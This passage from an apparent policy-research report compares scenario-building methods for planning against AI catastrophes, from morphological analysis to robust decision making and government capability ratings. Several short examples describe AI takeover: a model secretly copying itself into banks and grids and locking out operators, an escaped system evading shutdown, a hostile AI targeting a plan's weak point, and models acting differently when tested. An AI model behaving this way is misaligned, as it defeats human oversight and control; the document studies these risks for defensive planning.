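The critics disagree about how serious the failure was. Mazarr and colleagues think the basic process is sound and want a small team to keep inventing rough scenarios, so that leaders can choose a few for closer study. Fitzsimmons thinks one system cannot serve two kinds of decision. Someone choosing between two radar designs needs detailed assumptions that stay the same, which the system provided fairly well, but a defence secretary deciding how large an army the country needs has to see many different futures quickly and in outline. Fitzsimmons's explanation fits the events of 2011 better, since the system had plenty of variety by then and senior officials still found it too unwieldy to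 use.

### What carries over to AI

NATO's planners had big advantages over people who study AI catastrophe. They knew who the enemy was, could count its divisions, and had maps of the ground it would have to cross. Even so, a few days' warning or a modest change in loss rates could reverse the result of the standard war. Mazarr and colleagues conclude from Larson's history that scenarios are most reliable when there is a single, predictable threat, and that when there are many ambiguous threats, scenarios may only hide the uncertainty. AI clearly poses many ambiguous threats, so planners should trust any single AI scenario less than NATO could trust its standard war.

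Davis's test for strange mixtures of assumptions works just as well on AI scenarios. A takeover story might combine an AI that never makes a mistake with a company that ignores every alarm, or a reassuring story might combine a clumsy AI with governments that cooperate at once. A writer can change one assumption at a time to see whether the ending changes. The time between the first clear warning and the loss of control deserves particular attention because it corresponds to NATO's days of mobilization.

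Strong security at an AI company could stop a model from copying itself to outside computers and also stop criminals from stealing it, so theft may be a lesser-included case of takeover. The gradual decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe is not a lesser-included case, because better security does nothing to stop firms and governments from handing decisions to AI.

Sotala describes a gradual takeover that becomes sudden, which is the same pattern as in Davis's favourite threat. Researchers can classify both more easily if they record the speed of the build-up separately from the speed of the final crisis.

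No single office approves AI scenarios the way the Pentagon approves its own, so researchers are freer to disagree. But a company that has spent two years building tests for the four risks in the EU's code of practice will be reluctant to add a fifth. If regulators ever specify scenarios as well as risks, the Pentagon's experience suggests that companies will argue hard over the wording and then prepare for exactly the scenarios described.

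Cold War planners could hope to learn later whether they had been right. In 2005 Poland released Warsaw Pact files that included a 1979 exercise in which Pact forces advanced to the Rhine after an exchange of nuclear strikes. The exercise differed sharply from the purely conventional war that Thomson and Davis had simulated, although it does not prove what leaders would have done. Researchers cannot check threat models against a similar archive for AI systems that do not yet exist.

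AI researchers have a different advantage. They can experiment on the systems they worry about by putting a model in thousands of invented situations, which RAND could not do with the Soviet army. These tests are imperfect, since a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and later models may not resemble it. AI companies also decide whether to build the next system, while NATO could only prepare for the divisions that the Soviet Union chose to raise.

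## Building a scenario set from combinations of features

Davis's 20 uncertain factors gave more than a million versions of a war in Europe, too many to write out. Morphological analysis makes such numbers manageable. The analyst lists the dimensions on which possibilities differ, combines their values and removes any combinations that contradict themselves. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) traces the method to Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss-American astrophysicist who developed it at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. Zwicky used it to classify objects in space and to develop aircraft engines. Tom Ritchey, of the Swedish Morphological Society, later used computers to apply it to policy questions such as where to build bomb shelters.

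Combining features mechanically produces dull and unfamiliar scenarios as readily as vivid ones, which is its main attraction for people who worry that AI threat models are too alike.

### Five features and 108 combinations

The example in the table uses five dimensions. An actor is an AI system, person or organization whose actions drive the harm. Copies of one AI system count as one actor.

| Dimension | Question | Values |
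|---|---|---|
| Speed | How long does the main harm take? | Sudden (days or weeks); months (up to two years); decades (anything slower) |
| Actors | How many drive the harm? | One; many |
| Intent | Who means to seize control or do harm? | An AI; a human; nobody |
| Main loss | What do people chiefly lose? | Lives; human control; working institutions |
| Recovery | Can people recover? | Possible; impossible |

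Taking one value from each dimension gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations. One person could check 108 combinations for contradictions, but not a million. Ritchey (2015) explains in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* that the analyst can check pairs of values instead. If two values cannot occur together, the analyst can delete every combination that contains both.

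The table has 13 values. Matching each value with every value gives 13² = 169 pairings. Of these, 3² + 2² + 3² + 3² + 2² = 35 match values from the same dimension and don't count. The rest include every pair twice, so the number of pairs to check is

(169 − 35) ÷ 2 = 67

The saving is small here but grows quickly with the number of factors. For 20 factors with two values each, like Davis's, there are 760 pairs to check instead of 1,048,576 scenarios.

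### Contradictions and hunches

The analyst has to define the loss of "working institutions" before checking it against the other values. If it means the slow decay of courts, elections and public services, it can't be sudden. That pair appears in 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, so deleting it leaves 96. A looser definition would allow the pair, since a cyberattack like the one in Kasirzadeh's perfect storm could stop hospitals and governments from working within days. The analyst should therefore record the definition next to the deletion.

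Deleting the combinations that pair "decades" with "lives" would remove 12 more and leave 84, but this is much harder to justify because the two values don't contradict each other. Deaths can continue for decades even when people know the cause. Tobacco has killed tens of millions of people over decades, and governments knew about the danger for much of that time.

This deletion would even remove a well-known story, Production Web, in which people slowly run out of the resources they need to live. It would also remove combinations that have no well-known story, such as a catastrophe that unfolds over decades, involves one actor, is intended by nobody, kills people and leaves recovery possible. For example, a single AI system might assess most of the world's new medicines for 30 years and keep missing a side effect that shortens lives, until a statistician notices and regulators withdraw the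 drugs.

Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for ruling out a pair. Some pairs conflict in meaning. In a Swedish study of bomb shelters, a policy of building only in the largest cities contradicted a policy of giving everyone the same quality of shelter. Other pairs conflict with what people know about the world. A Japanese study, for example, ruled out preventing earthquakes because nobody can do so yet. Others are possible but undesirable. Swedish fire chiefs objected to giving rescue services expensive equipment without training, although it could easily be done. This last reason does not apply to catastrophe scenarios, because undesirable combinations can still happen.

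Ritchey also uses separate marks for "impossible" and "possible, but unlikely or far-fetched". With the second mark, the analyst could flag slow deaths as doubtful and still keep all 96 combinations. He insists that analysts record the reason for each decision, because people soon forget it and others will ask for it.

A subtler mistake is to delete a pair of features because of something outside both of their dimensions. None of the twelve well-known threat models discussed earlier combines an AI's intent with gradual harm, so an analyst might assume that the two don't go together. The likely justification is that people would catch an AI that plotted for decades, but that depends on how watchful people are, which is not one of the five dimensions. Ritchey advises asking, for every pair of dimensions, whether one directly limits the other, because analysts who also delete pairs over indirect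 connections can end up with almost no combinations left.

The share of combinations removed is a rough check on the analyst's judgment. Ritchey (2022) says in *General Morphological Analysis* that the pair check typically removes 90 or even 99 percent of a set. In the example it removed only 11 percent, or 22 percent with the dubious deletion. Ritchey's 2015 paper describes such low shares as normal for scenarios about the distant future, because it is hard to be confident that something will not happen. An analyst who removed 95 percent of the combinations from a set of AI catastrophes would probably be relying on hunches.

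### Choosing three that differ

Few planners can use all 96 scenarios, so most need a way to choose a smaller set. One simple method is to define the distance between two scenarios as the number of dimensions on which they differ, then pick a set in which even the closest two are far apart.

With three scenarios, the smallest distance between any two can be at most four. The number of actors has only two possible values, so at least two of the scenarios must have the same value. The same is true of recovery. The three distances therefore cannot all be five. If these are the only two matches and they fall in different pairs, the distances are four, four and five.

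Three stories reach this limit:

- **Lockout.** An AI company lets its newest model manage its computer security, and the model secretly copies itself into banks, power grids and military networks around the world. One weekend it locks out every human operator, and people live comfortably under its control but never regain their own.
- **Engineered plague.** The leader of a cult uses AI to design a contagious virus and releases it in several airports. It kills 300 million people in eight months before a vaccine stops it, and the survivors rebuild.
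- **Lost skills.** Over 40 years, courts, tax offices and hospitals replace their staff with competing AI systems, and each generation learns less about how to do the work. Errors build up until the institutions no longer function, and nobody has the knowledge or the trust to create new ones.

The table compares them with three familiar takeover stories: the paperclip maximizer, Cotra's account of a model that seizes control of its own rewards, and part two of Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*.

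| Scenario | Speed | Actors | Intent | Main loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockout | Sudden | One | AI | Human control | Impossible |
| Engineered plague | Months | One | Human | Lives | Possible |
| Lost skills | Decades | Many | Nobody | Working institutions | Impossible |
| Paperclip maximizer | Sudden | One | AI | Lives | Impossible |
| Cotra | Sudden | One | AI | Human control | Impossible |
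| Christiano, part two | Sudden | Many | AI | Human control | Impossible |

The new stories use all 13 values, while the takeover stories use only seven and have distances of one, one and two. Classifying Cotra's takeover as lasting months would make all three distances two, still only half the maximum. Lockout has the same values as Cotra's account, so the varied set still includes one sudden takeover, rather than three.

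Coverage would miss the contrast completely. Each set contains three different combinations out of 96, so both have a coverage of 3 percent.

Distance alone cannot determine the scenario set either. There are 142,880 ways to choose three combinations from the 96, and in 2,304 of them the smallest distance between any two combinations is four. The rule eliminates more than 98 percent of the possible sets but does not rank the rest, so a person still has to choose among them.

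### Simpler and more elaborate methods

Many scenario workshops work with fewer dimensions. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a common approach in which participants pick the two most uncertain influences on the future and combine them into a grid of four themes. Its example is a simplified version of the oil company Shell's 1972 planning. Oil producers either stay united or split, and the Middle East either stays at peace or goes to war. United producers and a war lead to an oil embargo, while divided producers and peace let economic growth continue.

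A two-by-two grid of scenarios is easy to remember and quick to make, but its writers fill in all the other dimensions by habit. For AI, speed would be an obvious axis, since scenarios typically distinguish between slow and fast growth in AI's abilities, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The other axis could be the number of AI systems. The seven stories that Clarke and Martin compared already fill all four cells of that grid, yet all of them are about AI taking over.

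Cross-impact balances, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, use more information than morphological analysis. Experts score how strongly each value promotes or hinders each value of the other dimensions. A combination is consistent if the pressures on each dimension favour the value it already has. Suppose that a scenario contains rivalry between states, weak safety rules and frequent accidents, and that experts give these invented scores for the influences on safety rules:

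| Influence (invented scores) | Weak rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states | +2 | −2 |
| Frequent accidents | −3 | +3 |
| Total | −1 | +1 |

Strict rules have the higher total, so the method rejects the scenario. The accidents should push governments to tighten the rules. Morphological analysis would keep the scenario, because any two of the three features can exist together.

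Cross-impact balances can therefore find tensions that a check of pairs would miss. But they need a score in each direction for every pair, or 134 scores in the example with five dimensions. They also favour stable situations, which is a drawback when studying catastrophes. A combination of weak rules and frequent accidents might last only two years before governments responded, but a disaster could easily happen in that time.

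Planners can also use distance to choose scenarios from a much larger set. In 2016 Henrik Carlsen, Robert Lempert and colleagues proposed using a computer to search for small sets of scenarios that are as diverse as possible, and combined this with a test of which futures would cause a plan to fail. A planner with fewer dimensions can keep every combination. Mengesha and colleagues do this with three dimensions that each have two values, which gives eight scenarios for each type of threat.

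### The British government's AI scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has used workshops and morphological analysis to write AI scenarios for other departments. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how GO-Science made the original set in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. The team listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them under five headings (capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation). It gave each heading two extreme outcomes, making 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It then compared every pair of outcomes, removed 19 combinations that seemed "particularly implausible or incoherent", and had experts vote on the remaining 13 to help choose five.

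This is a sensible way to get from 27 uncertainties to five stories in a few months, but the team removed 59 percent of the combinations and treated implausibility and incoherence as a single reason for removing them. Each judgement also removes a larger share of the combinations when every dimension has only two values. Ruling out one pair deletes a quarter of them (8 of 32), whereas ruling out "sudden" with "working institutions" in the example with 108 combinations deleted only one in nine.

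The team also left out any largely favourable future because it wanted scenarios that would strain government policy. None of the five scenarios scored above 3 for global cooperation on a scale from 1 to 5.

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, kept most of this framework. It made job losses a separate dimension, rewrote every scenario, and added a more hopeful one called Augmented Growth. The table gives the report's scores. A high score for distribution means many companies and countries have access to the best AI, and a high score for security means AI stays under control and misuse is limited.

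| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The distance between two scenarios is the sum of the differences between their rows, up to a maximum of 24. Slow Burn and Take-Off are furthest apart, at 17, and Transformation Economy and Take-Off are closest, at 8. The closest scenarios in the 2023 set were only 5 points apart out of a possible 20, so the new set is somewhat better spread. A set could be even more spread out. Five scenarios scored only with 1s and 5s could all be at least 12 points apart, though some might make little sense.

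The update also has no scenario that combines highly capable AI with low use. One of the 2023 scenarios did, with the highest score for capability and a score of only 2 for use. GO-Science says it generally assumed for the new set that more capable AI would lead to more adoption, but it acknowledges that adoption might not follow if access were limited or if laws and habits got in the way. The 2023 set therefore better explored the possibility of public resistance to powerful AI.

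These scenarios describe conditions in 2030 rather than catastrophes, but they contain the early stages of several threat models. In Take-Off, an AI system with hidden goals has gained control of critical systems. In Transformation Economy, AI mostly does what its operators want, but people overrule it less often over time and slowly lose influence over decisions, much as Kulveit and colleagues describe. A planner could use Take-Off as the starting point for a scenario about sudden takeover, and Transformation Economy for one about gradual loss of control.

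Variety can disappear again when people use the scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high capability and selected only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That was reasonable for a department asking how to manage advanced AI in hospitals. But if every department made the same choice, the government would stop planning for slower progress, which GO-Science had taken care to include.

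### Fifteen million futures

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applies morphological analysis to AI on a much larger scale. It uses 14 dimensions, including the speed of AI progress, rivalry between countries, the region where advanced AI appears, and companies' safety standards. The stated total is 47 values, but the results list 46. Those 46 values give 15,116,544 combinations of one value per dimension, and 981 pairs of values from different dimensions.

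AI researchers, risk analysts and others rated each value separately in a survey, which received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact. *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, a call for participants, explained that people would rank the elements of scenarios, not finished scenarios, to allow a search for new combinations. One advantage is that people never see a whole plot, so a gripping one cannot affect how they rate its parts.

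On scales from 0 to 1, respondents gave a very fast jump in AI capabilities the highest impact score of any value, 0.88. They gave it a likelihood score of 0.45, compared with 0.55 for each of two more moderate speeds. They also thought it more likely that several powers would have advanced AI (0.66) than that one small group would (0.38). Kilian and colleagues suggest that researchers were slowly finding flaws in the standard story of a rapid takeover by one system. The results are dated, since respondents thought powerful general AI was most likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years.

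A bigger problem is how the study combined its ratings. Kilian and colleagues scored each pair of values by averaging their separate ratings, which doesn't measure whether the two values fit together. The likelihood rating for a fast jump (0.45) averages 0.44 with the rating for advanced AI taking more than 40 years (0.43), and 0.435 with the rating for advanced AI within 20 years (0.42). The two pairs score almost the same, even though the study found a strong negative correlation between ratings of a fast jump and ratings of a wait of more than 40 years.

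An algorithm then grouped pairs with similar scores to provide material for scenarios. Two very different futures could end up in the same group because people considered them equally likely and equally harmful. Grouping by score may be useful for ranking dangers, but choosing by distance is better for finding a varied set.

### Where the method breaks down

Scenarios built by combining features will miss any dimension that nobody thought to include. The 108 combinations do not cover where a catastrophe starts, how capable the AI is, or whether people resist. Lockout, Engineered plague and Lost skills differ almost as much as the scheme allows, but all three could take place in the same country and among people who barely protest. Adding three possible public reactions would raise the total to 324 combinations and the number of pairs to 106. Planners can look for missing dimensions in published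 lists, such as Chin's seven dimensions, and by asking outsiders, but nobody can prove that a list is complete.

Ritchey recommends adding a value such as "none of the above" when a list of values leaves no valid option. This keeps analysts from forcing an unusual case into a value that doesn't fit. The added value covers possibilities they haven't thought of, but it doesn't help them identify those possibilities.

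Morphological analysis also gives every combination equal weight. A sudden takeover that kills everyone counts as one combination out of 96, and so does a brief coup from which a country recovers. The distance measure gives every dimension equal weight too, so the difference between one actor and many counts as much as the difference between a disaster that people survive and one that ends civilization. Planners can give some differences more weight, but they then have to justify the weights.

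Splitting a value also changes the shares. An AI's intent accounts for one third of the original 108 combinations. If an analyst divides it into "seeks power" and "pursues some other goal", there are 144 combinations, and an AI's intent accounts for half of them, although the dangers are the same.

Ritchey suggests merging two neighbouring values if they get the same marks in every pair. That works well when an analyst has ruled out many pairs, but not here, because the only contradiction involves speed and the main loss. The rule would merge "one" with "many" and all three kinds of intent, leaving very few combinations to choose from.

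A combination can also pass every check and still lack a believable story. Consider a loss of human control that is sudden, unintended and permanent. Each pair of these features is possible. The Flash Crash was sudden and unintended, a takeover could be sudden and permanent, and the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe is unintended and permanent. But when all three are combined, it is hard to explain why people could not take back control, since no one would be trying to stop them. Checking pairs can't reveal this problem because it appears only when all three features are present. The analyst should mark such a combination "no story yet" and ask someone else to try to find a story before deleting it.

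Abdelwahed and colleagues object more generally that morphological analysis and cross-impact balances produce an end state and leave out the events that lead to it. Their program, Polyscene, searches for sequences of events instead. An analyst writes rules for what each actor can do and what must remain true throughout. In the Shell example, an embargo can last only while the oil producers stay united. The program then finds every outcome the actors can reach within a fixed number of events.

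In a test with six countries and their relations as of January 2021, the program found eight outcomes reachable within five events. These included wars between five of the 15 possible pairs of countries. By January 2026, wars had broken out between three of the 15 pairs, and all three were among the five. Five pairs chosen at random would include all three about 2 percent of the time. But countries that are already hostile are an easy guess, and Abdelwahed and colleagues published the program after the wars had started, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. In a test on shipping through the Suez Canal, the program found the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

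A similar program could help show which AI catastrophes have a complete chain of events behind them. It would need rules for what an advanced AI system could do, how quickly companies would notice, and whether governments would act. Experts disagree about all three, so they would probably have to run the program many times with different rules to see which catastrophes kept appearing.

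## Choosing scenarios by which plans they would defeat

A planner can also choose scenarios by starting with a plan, finding the conditions in which it fails, and using those conditions as the scenarios. Three catastrophes that differ as much as possible may have little bearing on what the planner has to decide. Suppose a government wants to know whether it could shut down an escaped AI system within three days. Many of the 96 combinations in the earlier example involve no escaped system, so they would not test the plan, and several of the others would defeat it for the same reason.

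Researchers at RAND developed this approach for problems with deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, use the term for situations where analysts do not know, or decision-makers cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the possible outcomes are, or how to value them. People who study AI catastrophe disagree about all three.

### Robust decision making

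Planners often predict the most likely future and then look for the best plan for that future. In robust decision making, they start with a candidate plan and search for futures in which it does badly. A robust plan does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best plan in any of them.

The analyst begins by listing four things. For the shutdown plan, they might include:

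- actions the government can take, such as giving an agency the power to disconnect data centres
- uncertain factors outside its control, such as how fast the AI system copies itself
- measures of success, such as the number of deaths
- relationships between these, such as how the number of copies affects the time needed to find them all

A computer then simulates each plan in hundreds to millions of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions. Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this on the world's economy and environment in the 21st century, with RAND experts standing in for people with different values. No fixed policy proved robust, whether it stayed the course or made a crash effort. The most promising strategy set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted policy every year to meet them, as long as the cost stayed within limits. The team then asked the experts to invent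 surprises and tested the strategy against those too. The team did not offer the strategy as policy advice, because the analysis had too little detail and too few participants.

Plans need to be compared with their alternatives because every defence fails in some AI takeover scenarios. Analysts can measure a plan's regret, the gap between its result and that of the best available plan in the same future. Suppose, with invented scores from 0 to 100, that better security and an emergency shutdown both score 0 against a superintelligent system. If these are the only two plans, both have a regret of 0, and the scenario gives no reason to prefer either. If a third plan, not building the system, scores 90, the other two each have a regret of 90. A scenario in which every defence fails can therefore help someone decide whether to allow a system to be built, but not which defence to choose.

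### Finding the conditions for failure

A list of a million simulated futures is hard to use, so scenario discovery reduces it to a few simple conditions. Groves and Lempert applied the method to water management in California in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (2007), using statistics to find the simulated futures that mattered most to water managers' choices. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert developed the method further in 2010.

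In an invented example, an analyst tests the shutdown plan in 1,000 futures, and it fails in 200. The analyst then looks for conditions that describe most of the failures and few of the successes.

| Conditions (all figures invented) | Futures that meet them | Failures among these | Share of all 200 failures caught | Share of chosen futures that are failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the escape for five days | 400 | 180 | 90% | 45% |
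| The same, and at least a third of data centres ignore the shutdown order | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| The same, and the system makes over 1,000 copies a day | 90 | 86 | 43% | 96% |

The scenario in the second row is probably the most useful. It covers 180 futures, and the plan fails in 150 of them (83 percent), which is 75 percent of all 200 failures. The plan fails in only 50 of the other 820 futures (6 percent). The first scenario includes more of the failures, but also 220 futures in which the plan works. The plan fails in nearly all of the third scenario's futures, but that scenario misses more than half of the failures.

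Researchers call the share of failures that a description catches its "coverage", which is different from a scenario set's coverage of an outcome space. They call the share of caught cases that are failures its "density". *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) explains that improving one often worsens the other, and that improving both usually requires a more complicated description. An analyst could describe all 200 failures perfectly with 200 separate rules, but nobody could plan with them. Choosing between simple and complicated descriptions therefore needs human judgement.

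The most common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all the futures and repeatedly removes a thin slice. In the example, it might remove the 50 futures in which people notice the escape soonest. If only 2 of those were failures, the share of failures would rise from 20 percent to 198 ÷ 950, or 20.8 percent. At each step the algorithm removes the slice that raises this share most, and at the end it checks whether putting any slices back would raise it further.

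Real results can be less tidy than the invented ones. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* reanalyses the data from Bryant and Lempert's 2010 paper, in which 89 of 882 simulated futures were of interest. Every future that meets the first set of conditions it finds is of interest, but those conditions cover only 51 percent of the 89, so an analyst who stopped there would miss about half.

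The method also works less well when two factors can offset each other. Suppose the shutdown plan fails whenever noticing an escape and responding to it take more than seven days in total. A rule with a separate limit for each factor can only approximate this, because a four-day response is in time only if the escape is noticed within three days. Ter Horst and colleagues tested an algorithm that can combine factors in a single rule, but it did not outperform the established algorithms.

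These percentages depend partly on which futures the analyst chose to simulate, so they are not probabilities. The plan failed in 20 percent of the simulated futures, but choosing more futures with slow detection would have raised that figure. Davis had the same problem in 1988, when he could not say what it meant for NATO to win "half the time".

But a planner who knows the conditions under which a plan fails can ask how likely they would have to be to justify changing it. Suppose that a failed shutdown would cost $200 billion, and that a stronger plan would prevent every failure under the conditions in the second row for an extra $5 billion. If the futures in that row are equally likely, the stronger plan is worth buying when the probability of those conditions is above 5 ÷ (200 × 0.83), or about 3 percent. People who put that probability at 5 percent and at 40 percent can then agree on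 what to do, though someone who puts it at 1 percent will still object.

### What is missing for AI

California's water managers have rainfall records and models of how water moves through rivers and reservoirs, but AI risk has no equivalent model that most experts accept. Jackson and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on the best way to model AI risk, although the EU's code of practice calls for companies to use "state of the art" methods. Engineers can usually list the ways a nuclear reactor might fail, but general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide its errors. Threat models have become more detailed, but most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative.

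Lempert and colleagues designed their method for use when people disagree over the model. An analyst could test the shutdown plan in one model where AI improves suddenly and another where it improves slowly, and look for conditions that defeat the plan in both. But someone still has to write down each model's rules, including what an escaped system could do and how quickly officials would respond.

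People can judge by hand whether a plan would fail in each scenario, but they are likely to learn less than they would from a simulation. Suppose a planner assumes that shutting down one AI system prevents a catastrophe only when that system is acting alone and means to do harm. In the earlier example, this is true of 16 of the 96 combinations, so the plan fails in the other 80. A search for what those 80 have in common would only return the planner's own assumption. A simulation is more likely to surprise the planner, because several simple rules can interact in ways their author did not expect.

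A hostile AI might look for a plan's weak point, whereas a drought happens regardless of where a reservoir system is weakest. If the AI could choose among the 1,000 futures in the example, it would choose one of the 200 in which the plan fails. The share of futures in which the plan fails would then matter much less than whether the AI could bring one of them about. This favours plans that are hard to get around, and it is one reason to test takeover scenarios differently from accidents.

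Analysts also have to agree on what counts as failure. Everyone would count extinction, but a plan that keeps people alive and comfortable under AI rule would avoid catastrophe by Barrett and Baum's definition and not by Kulveit and colleagues'.

### From scenarios to capabilities

Governments can use scenarios without simulating them by asking what each would require them to do. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), Davis defines capabilities-based planning as planning under uncertainty to provide capabilities that suit a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces choices. He contrasts it with building forces for a specific threat and scenario. Planners can still study particular enemies. *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (National Academies, 2005) attributes the problem with the earlier approach more to its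 reliance on single scenarios than to its use of threats.

Davis began with 15 possible wars and interventions, from a North Korean invasion of South Korea to American attacks on drug lords. He used the list only to broaden the imagination, since it left out details such as how much warning there would be. He then picked out seven difficult missions that could arise in many of the wars, such as stopping an invading army quickly.

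The next step was to break each mission into parts. To stop an invasion, American forces would have to arrive with supplies, establish command and communications, get past air defences, and attack the moving army. Davis suggested a goal of stopping the army within about 100 km. An army that advances 40 to 100 km a day covers that distance in one to two and a half days, so all four parts would have to work almost immediately unless something slowed it. He left open how to get past the air defences, because a planner who specified a particular aircraft might overlook a missile that would work better.

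This method still depends on the original list and on what planners take from it. Davis's 15 scenarios included an American invasion to change a hostile government, as happened in Iraq a year later. But none of his seven missions was to govern or police a country after an invasion. He offered them only as illustrations, though, and focused on forces sent abroad to fight.

### A pilot for AI emergencies

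In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot that applies capability-based planning to AI. They chose four classes of threat and, for each class, three axes with two possible values.

| Class | Three axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI concentrated or widely spread; harm tangible or intangible; AI has improved itself or has not |
| Concentration of power | Intended or unintended; AI use authorized or unauthorized; AI acts alone or needs human approval |
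| AI and biology | Intended or unintended; AI use authorized or unauthorized; AI concentrated or widely spread |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or unintended; AI concentrated or widely spread; AI acts alone or needs human approval |

The full set would have 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the number as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

The team also listed 65 government capabilities. Each pairs an action with a target, such as containing the computing power that an AI system runs on. For every capability and scenario, the raters were to answer five questions:

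- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it, because nothing could replace it?
- How effective would it be, on a scale from 1 to 3?
- How much harm would it do to others, on the same scale?

The answers are kept separate instead of being added into one score, so a government can apply whatever rule suits its aims. Under a "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in a scenario if it is needed, its effectiveness is at least 2 and its harm is at most 2. A stricter rule counts only capabilities with an effectiveness of 3, meaning they could change the course of the crisis. Another counts only irreplaceable capabilities in scenarios that threaten human existence. None of these rules requires estimating the scenarios' probabilities.

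Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If this result held up, governments could start work on both before agreeing on which AI catastrophe is most likely. But under the stricter rule, mobilizing institutions counted in only 4 percent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use counted in 32 percent, the highest share of any capability. Coordination seems to help a little in many crises, and containment could decide the outcome in a smaller number.

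Loss of control was especially demanding because some of its scenarios needed 12 of the rated capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 had a 90 percent chance of working (an invented figure) and they were independent, the whole response would work only 28 percent of the time. By the team's measure, governments could not improvise 62 percent of the capabilities needed for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power, compared with 38 percent for biology and 36 percent for cyberattacks. The raters thought existing institutions could handle more of the work for biology and cyberattacks.

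These results are very weak evidence about what governments need. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and called the pilot "arguably underpowered". Rating everything several times would take thousands of judgements.

One rating rule may also have favoured coordination. Raters had to assume that any capability needed earlier in a response was missing and that any needed later was present. Someone rating the mobilization of institutions could therefore assume that the government had good containment tools to mobilize, while someone rating containment had to assume that earlier steps had failed. The rule makes the ratings consistent but probably makes the first steps in a response look more useful than the later ones.

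The capabilities needed varied about as much within a class as between classes. A planner who knew only that a crisis involved "loss of control" would therefore know little about how to respond, and preparing for one example from each class would not be enough. The finding is plausible, but the team had chosen scenarios within each class to be as different as possible, which would have increased the variation. A sample of the scenarios people usually write about might vary much less.

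### The pilot's own tilt

Mengesha and colleagues tried to avoid a biased selection, but several of their choices favoured sudden and severe events. Where possible, they preferred classes and scenarios with clear triggers or tangible harm, because these make it easier to say when a crisis begins and where a government could step in. This preference is reasonable for emergency planning, but it works against including the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which has no clear starting point.

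No axis covers how fast a scenario unfolds. Half of the planned loss-of-control scenarios involve AI that has improved itself, a common step in stories of sudden takeover, and no axis requires any of them to unfold over decades. The loss-of-control class does have an axis for intangible harm, which leaves room for a loss of influence without deaths. In one concentration-of-power scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", none of the rated capabilities was indispensable to the response. The team suggests that either their list has a gap or the problem is not an emergency. Rating the capabilities for a gradual loss of control might well produce the same result.

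When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team kept the more severe one. This comes close to treating the milder ones as lesser-included cases, which a plan for the severe one would also cover. The pilot gives that assumption some support, since nine of the 13 capabilities were useful in global catastrophes that did not threaten human existence. The existential scenarios added only the other four, all forms of containment. But the team had not rated the remaining 52 capabilities, some of which the dropped milder scenarios might have needed.

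The team also compared its scenarios with GO-Science's five descriptions of the world in 2030. Every scenario could occur in at least two of them. Most fitted Take-Off, in which AI advances quickly, better than Slow Burn, in which most could not occur. Someone who expects slow progress would have little use for many of the scenarios. Someone who expects AI to automate its own development soon could answer that a set of AI emergencies should lean towards fast progress, but that answer depends on a judgement about probability, which the method was meant to avoid.

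When planners leave out probabilities, the mix of scenarios acts as a hidden set of weights, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, so dangers that appear in more scenarios have more influence. Suppose a planner has 32 scenarios. Emergency shutdown helps in 14 of them (44 percent), and limits on how far ministries rely on AI help in 10 (31 percent). If the planner adds eight scenarios about gradual decline, and the limits help in all of them while shutdown helps in none, the ranking reverses to 45 percent for the limits and 35 percent for shutdown, even though neither capability has changed.

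Because the team published its axes and selection rules, others can find and correct these biases. A second team could add speed as an axis, or keep the mildest scenario in each combination, and see whether the same capabilities still ranked highest.

### Terrorism, hurricanes and influenza

Mengesha and colleagues cite the United States as a warning about unbalanced scenario sets. After the September 2001 attacks, the Homeland Security Council wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios to help decide what police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers should be able to do. *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists them as 12 terrorist attacks and three natural disasters: an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The first scenario in the official *National Planning Scenarios* (2006) is terrorists detonating a 10-kiloton nuclear bomb.

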